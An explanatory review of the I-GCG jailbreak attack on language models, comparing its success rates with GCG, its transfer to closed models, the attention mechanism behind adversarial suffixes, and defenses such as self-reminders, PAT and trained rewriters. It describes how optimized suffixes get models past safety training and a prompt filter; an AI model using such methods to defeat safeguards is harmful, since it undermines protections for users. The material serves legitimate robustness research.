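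| Model | GCG | MC-GCG | GCG, tuned | MC-GCG, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 6.58 | 5.32 | 5.34 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 3.56 | 3.05 | 3.34 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 4.23 | 3.55 | 3.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.78 | 1.87 | 1.68 | 1.35 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.55 | 3.17 | 2.72 | 2.84 |
| Average | 4.43 | 3.88 | 3.26 | 3.20 |

With default settings, the update lowered the loss on four of the five models, by an average of 0.55 across all five. The researchers then tuned both methods on Qwen-2.5-7B, using an automated search of 100 trials for each. Tuning lowered plain GCG's loss by 1.17, about twice as much as the update had. After tuning, the two methods differed by 0.06, which is negligible because losses typically varied by 1 or more between targets and tuned GCG was better on three of the five models.

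Tuning also reversed the order of MC-GCG and a version of TAO-Attack that the researchers had reduced to its search method. TAO-Attack's average loss was lower than MC-GCG's with default settings (3.26 against 3.88) but higher after tuning (3.46 against 3.20). When a method beats an untuned rival, the rival's poor settings may therefore explain the result more than a better algorithm does. Jia and colleagues' update kept its lead when they varied the size of GCG's shortlist, but they didn't tune GCG's other settings.

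These losses don't translate directly into attack success rates. A small reduction in loss can decide whether a model complies with a request, and forcing a model to produce random tokens is a different problem from getting it to agree in a way that makes sense in context. *Claudini* warns that a method that ranks poorly on this task isn't necessarily a weak attack. The comparison weakens the case for the multi-coordinate update as a general improvement in search, but it doesn't test the template or the easy-to-hard initialization.

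*Claudini* uses the name "I-GCG" for a different attack, which Qizhang Li and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2024. The results listed under that name, including an ASR of 48% against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, are therefore not for Jia and colleagues' I-GCG.

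## What does the attack show about the robustness of safety training?

GCG succeeded on 54% of the 50 requests tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and I-GCG succeeded on all 50 with the same model weights. The 23 requests where GCG failed were therefore not evidence that the model was safe. Jia and colleagues compared nine attacks on this model and found success rates from 4% to 100%, so the same model could look almost secure or completely insecure depending on the attack.

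### What a failed attack leaves open

An attack success rate is a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, provided the judges were right about which attacks succeeded. If a search finds working suffixes for 27 requests out of 50, the model is vulnerable on at least those 27. For the other 23, either no suffix works or the search missed the ones that do. There are about 10^90 possible suffixes, too many to try them all, but I-GCG settled the question for these 23 requests by finding a working suffix for each one.

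Safety training can still increase the computation an attack needs. In Xu and colleagues' re-test, I-GCG needed about nine times as many steps against Llama 2 as against Qwen2.5-7B when it started from a fixed suffix. But when I-GCG started from a suffix taken from an easier request, it needed only about five minutes per request on Llama 2 with a single data-center GPU, which would deter few attackers.

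These results apply to an attacker who has the model's weights and runs a separate search for each request. They don't show that someone who can only send messages to a model could find the same suffixes. An attacker with the weights can more easily use prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. I-GCG therefore adds little to what the owner of an open-weight model can already do. It is more useful as evidence of how much text in the user's message alone can change a model's behavior, which matters for hosted services if the suffixes transfer to them.

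### Why forcing the opening works

The probability of a harmful answer that begins with a compliant opening is a product of two factors:

p(opening and harmful answer) = p(opening) × p(harmful answer | opening)

Qi and colleagues argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025) that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. If so, training makes p(opening) very small but leaves p(harmful answer | opening) fairly large. GCG then only has to raise p(opening), and prefilling sets it to 1.

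This explanation, often called shallow alignment, is incomplete. If safety training affected only the opening of a response, a suffix that produced the target response would almost always produce a harmful answer too. But models sometimes give the target response and then refuse, as in the example that led Jia and colleagues to change the template. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) found enough of these failed attacks to analyze them as a separate group in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. The pseudo-harmful outputs that Xu and colleagues saw from I-GCG are a related failure.

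One of Xu and colleagues' experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat suggests that these later refusals matter. With I-GCG's template, their search method succeeded on 65% of requests, in an average of 620 steps. When they replaced the template with a penalty on refusals after the target response, it succeeded on 100%, in an average of 261 steps. Some of that gain may come from dropping the template, because the template makes the target response harder to reach. But penalizing later refusals probably would not have helped if safety training had no effect after the opening of the response.

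### What the suffix does inside the model

Ben-Tov and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind GCG's suffixes by studying attention, the part of a language model that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. They optimized 1,200 suffixes on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, each for a single request, and tested them on 741 harmful requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

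They then took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to the marker that opens the model's turn. Nearly all the jailbreaks failed, even when the researchers forced the answer to start with "Sure". When they supplied a whole affirmative opening, the block still stopped more than 60% of the jailbreaks for most suffixes, so the suffix must do more than produce the opening.

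The reverse experiment used 300 pairs of failed and successful prompts for the same request. Copying the attention output at the marker from the successful prompt into the failed one made the jailbreak work in most cases. This supports a version of the shallow-alignment account in which the attack works mainly through a few tokens just before the reply, although its effect lasts beyond the opening words of the reply.

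At the marker, GCG's suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much to the attention output as other kinds of suffix, including handwritten jailbreaks. In the example that Ben-Tov and colleagues plotted layer by layer, the harmful request's contribution fell almost to zero. The model plausibly refuses less often because the harmful request has little influence at the point where the reply begins. The request is still in the prompt, so the model can use it later to write the answer.

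Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to dominate attention more strongly. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was a moderate 0.55 in one of the model's later layers, so attention explains only part of why some suffixes work on more requests than others.

These experiments used GCG, not I-GCG. Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest that starting from an existing jailbreak, as I-GCG does, helps partly because the starting text already dominates the model's attention. Their evidence comes from searches that started from handwritten jailbreaks.

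They also turned the finding into a defense, by shrinking the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's message to the marker. On a set of prompts chosen so that GCG succeeded 60% of the time, this cut its success rate to 9% on Gemma-2-2B, 16% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24% on Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on two general benchmarks fell by at most about two percentage points. However, the suffixes came from searches on the unmodified models, and a new search against the modified models might have found some that still worked.

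### Do the suffixes transfer to other models?

Jia and colleagues optimized suffixes on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B and tried them on four other models. Xu and colleagues used only Vicuna-7B.

| Target model | Tested by | GCG | I-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Jia and colleagues | 52% | 62% |
| Starling-7B | Jia and colleagues | 54% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 | Jia and colleagues | 86% | 90% |
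| GPT-4 | Jia and colleagues | 20% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Xu and colleagues | 4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | Xu and colleagues | 0% | 4% |

Xu and colleagues searched for a universal suffix over 500 steps, using 25 of the 50 requests, and then tested it on all 50. The search had already used half of the test requests, which should have favored the attack. They collected one answer per request, with the model's random sampling turned off.

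Jia and colleagues say they followed GCG's settings, but they don't specify the exact versions of the closed models or how many suffixes they tried per request. In Zou and colleagues' original experiments, counting the best of several suffixes nearly doubled GCG's success rate on GPT-3.5, to almost exactly the 86% that Jia and colleagues report for it. This way of counting could explain much of the gap between the two tests on GPT-3.5. Later versions of the models may also have been harder to attack.

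Neither test gives good evidence that I-GCG transfers better than GCG. If Jia and colleagues used their usual 50 requests, the four-point gaps on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are two requests each. I-GCG did better on all four of their targets, but results vary widely between searches. In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated each GCG search three times, using 20 requests to find a universal prompt and 200 to test it. GCG's average success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo was 47% with prompts from Llama-3-8B and 57% with prompts from Llama-2-7B. The standard deviation between runs was 18 to 20 points, much larger than the four-point gaps between I-GCG and GCG.

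On GPT-4, GCG averaged only 6% to 7% in the same experiments. Xu and colleagues' 0% is compatible with that, since a true rate of up to about 7% could plausibly produce no successes in 50 attempts. GCG did even worse between some open models. Prompts found on Llama 2 worked on 2.5% of requests to Llama 3, and prompts found on Llama 3 worked on 2.2% of requests to Llama 2. Yang and colleagues argue that demanding an exact target response steers the search toward prompts that work only on the model used to find them. If they are right, I-GCG's longer target could make this problem worse.

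A low transfer rate is also only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability to transferred suffixes. In the re-test where I-GCG scored 30% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, TAO-Attack scored 82% with a suffix from the same open model.

### How well do defenses stop I-GCG?

Jia and colleagues tested three defenses that change the prompt without retraining the model. In-context defense (ICD) adds examples of refusals, self-reminder adds an instruction to behave responsibly, and prompt adversarial tuning (PAT) adds defensive text optimized against attacks. They compared I-GCG with GCG and with AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm to evolve readable jailbreak prompts.

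| Defense | GCG | AutoDAN | I-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| ICD | 28% | 4% | 22% |
| Self-reminder | 40% | 8% | 74% |
| PAT | 6% | 2% | 18% |

Self-reminder would have seemed to work very well if tested only against AutoDAN, but it failed against I-GCG on about three requests in four. It also looked effective in a small test of handwritten attacks by Niloy and Rahaman (2026), reported in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*. A self-reminder lowered the success rate by 40 percentage points on each of two small open models, to 10% for Mistral-7B and 5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Niloy and Rahaman used only 20 prompts per model and call the result provisional because their automated judge had known defects.

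Xu and colleagues also tested I-GCG against PAT, and it succeeded on 60% of requests instead of 18%. It succeeded on 86% against robust prompt optimization (RPO), another defense that adds optimized text. Neither team names the model it defended. Jia and colleagues' success rates without a defense match those they reported for Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, and rule out Llama-2-7B-Chat as the model they used.

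The two tests of PAT may also differ in whether the attacker could adapt to the defense. Xu and colleagues report an average of 257 steps against PAT, so they evidently ran the search with the defense in place. Their limit must have been below 1,000 steps, because otherwise the 40% of searches that failed would have brought the average to at least 400 on their own. It was probably the 500 steps that I-GCG normally gets after its initialization, which suggests that this test used the full method. Jia and colleagues don't say whether they searched against the defended model or reused suffixes found on the undefended one. Reusing suffixes would make a defense look stronger than it is, so defenses should be tested against attacks tuned to them.

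Xu and colleagues also tried their universal suffix on Llama-2-7B-Chat with two defenses that adjust the model's internal activations. With one defense, SCANS, the suffix cut the refusal rate from 94% to 4%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they identified refusals by stock phrases, so a nonsensical answer counted as not refusing. SCANS was also an odd choice, since its inventors designed it to reduce unnecessary refusals. In the test of the other defense, the model had to choose between a safe and an unsafe answer, and the suffix lowered the probability of the safe choice only from 99% to 90%.

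*Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) compared more defenses against I-GCG, on the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The figures below are the shares of answers that Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged as harmful.

| Defense | What it does | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
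| None | | 84% | 92% |
| Paraphrasing | GPT-4 rewords the prompt | 80% | 86% |
| Retokenization | Splits words into different tokens | 74% | 80% |
| SmoothLLM | Combines answers to randomly altered copies of the prompt | 64% | 73% |
| Prompt restoration | Reconstructs the request from the model's answer | 60% | 65% |
| Defensive prompt patch | Adds optimized defensive text | 55% | 60% |
| Trained rewriter | A small model rewrites the prompt | 48% | 56% |
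| Trained rewriter with online learning | The rewriter also learns from prompts that the main model refuses | 33% | 30% |

The high rate after paraphrasing is surprising, since rewording should destroy an unreadable suffix. The models may have answered many of these requests without needing a suffix, but the comparison doesn't include requests sent without an attack. The measured rate also depends on the judge. Without a defense, I-GCG's success rate on OLMo 2 was 84% by Llama Guard, 68% by a phrase check and 50% by a measure of similarity to sample answers.

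The trained rewriter performed best, and Kaneko and colleagues tested it on attacks they had left out of its initial training. They applied the attacks to the defended models, but they don't explain how I-GCG computed gradients when another model was rewriting its prompts. The benefit of online learning may also be smaller in practice. An attacker with a private copy of an open model can finish the search there and send only the final suffix to a hosted service, so the rewriter can't learn from the failed attempts.

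Three other defenses came within about three percentage points of the trained rewriter against I-GCG. GradSafe examines the model's gradients, JBShield examines its internal representations, and DETAM shifts its attention from the attack tokens back to the user's request. DETAM's result fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that GCG's suffixes work by dominating attention.

None of these evaluations tested I-GCG against a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model finds very improbable. Such a filter would probably catch many of I-GCG's unreadable suffixes, at least until attackers started searching for more natural ones. Filters can also be attacked. Jia and colleagues attacked a text classifier that screens prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Random search got prohibited images past it 57% of the time, and adding I-GCG's initialization and multi-coordinate update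 raised this to 83%.

### Does adversarial training help?

I-GCG succeeded on 12% of requests against Zephyr-R2D2, which was adversarially trained against GCG, while GCG succeeded on 6%. If the test used 50 requests, the difference is only three requests, which is weak evidence that I-GCG defeats adversarial training better than GCG does. The results are much better evidence that this training works against both attacks, since I-GCG succeeded on 100% of requests against every undefended model that Jia and colleagues attacked directly.

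However, the protection doesn't extend to every kind of attack. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion reached a 100% success rate on the same model by combining random search with a different handwritten prompt. Llama 2 is also vulnerable to a kind of attack it wasn't trained on. Its developers trained it on attacks that human testers had found, and it resists several automated attacks well, but I-GCG defeats it completely.

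### How do current models compare?

Newer open models aren't necessarily harder to attack. Qwen2.5-7B is more recent than Llama 2, but I-GCG defeats it far more quickly. Xu and colleagues also ran I-GCG and TAO-Attack on Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025 that can write out its reasoning before it answers. Both attacks took fewer than 100 steps on average, with reasoning on or off. If failed searches ran for at least 500 steps, I-GCG succeeded on more than 80% of the requests in both modes. Reasoning didn't stop either attack, but both took longer with it on, so it may make the model somewhat harder to attack.

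I-GCG's 2024 results don't describe current closed models. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the two Gemini models are several generations old, and the attack mostly failed even on GPT-4. A suffix that transfers to a closed model may still have to get past filters on the user's message and the model's answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nearly all leading developers use adversarial training, which may make old suffixes even less useful. But an old suffix's failure doesn't show that a current model is secure, just as GCG's failures didn't show that Llama 2 was secure.
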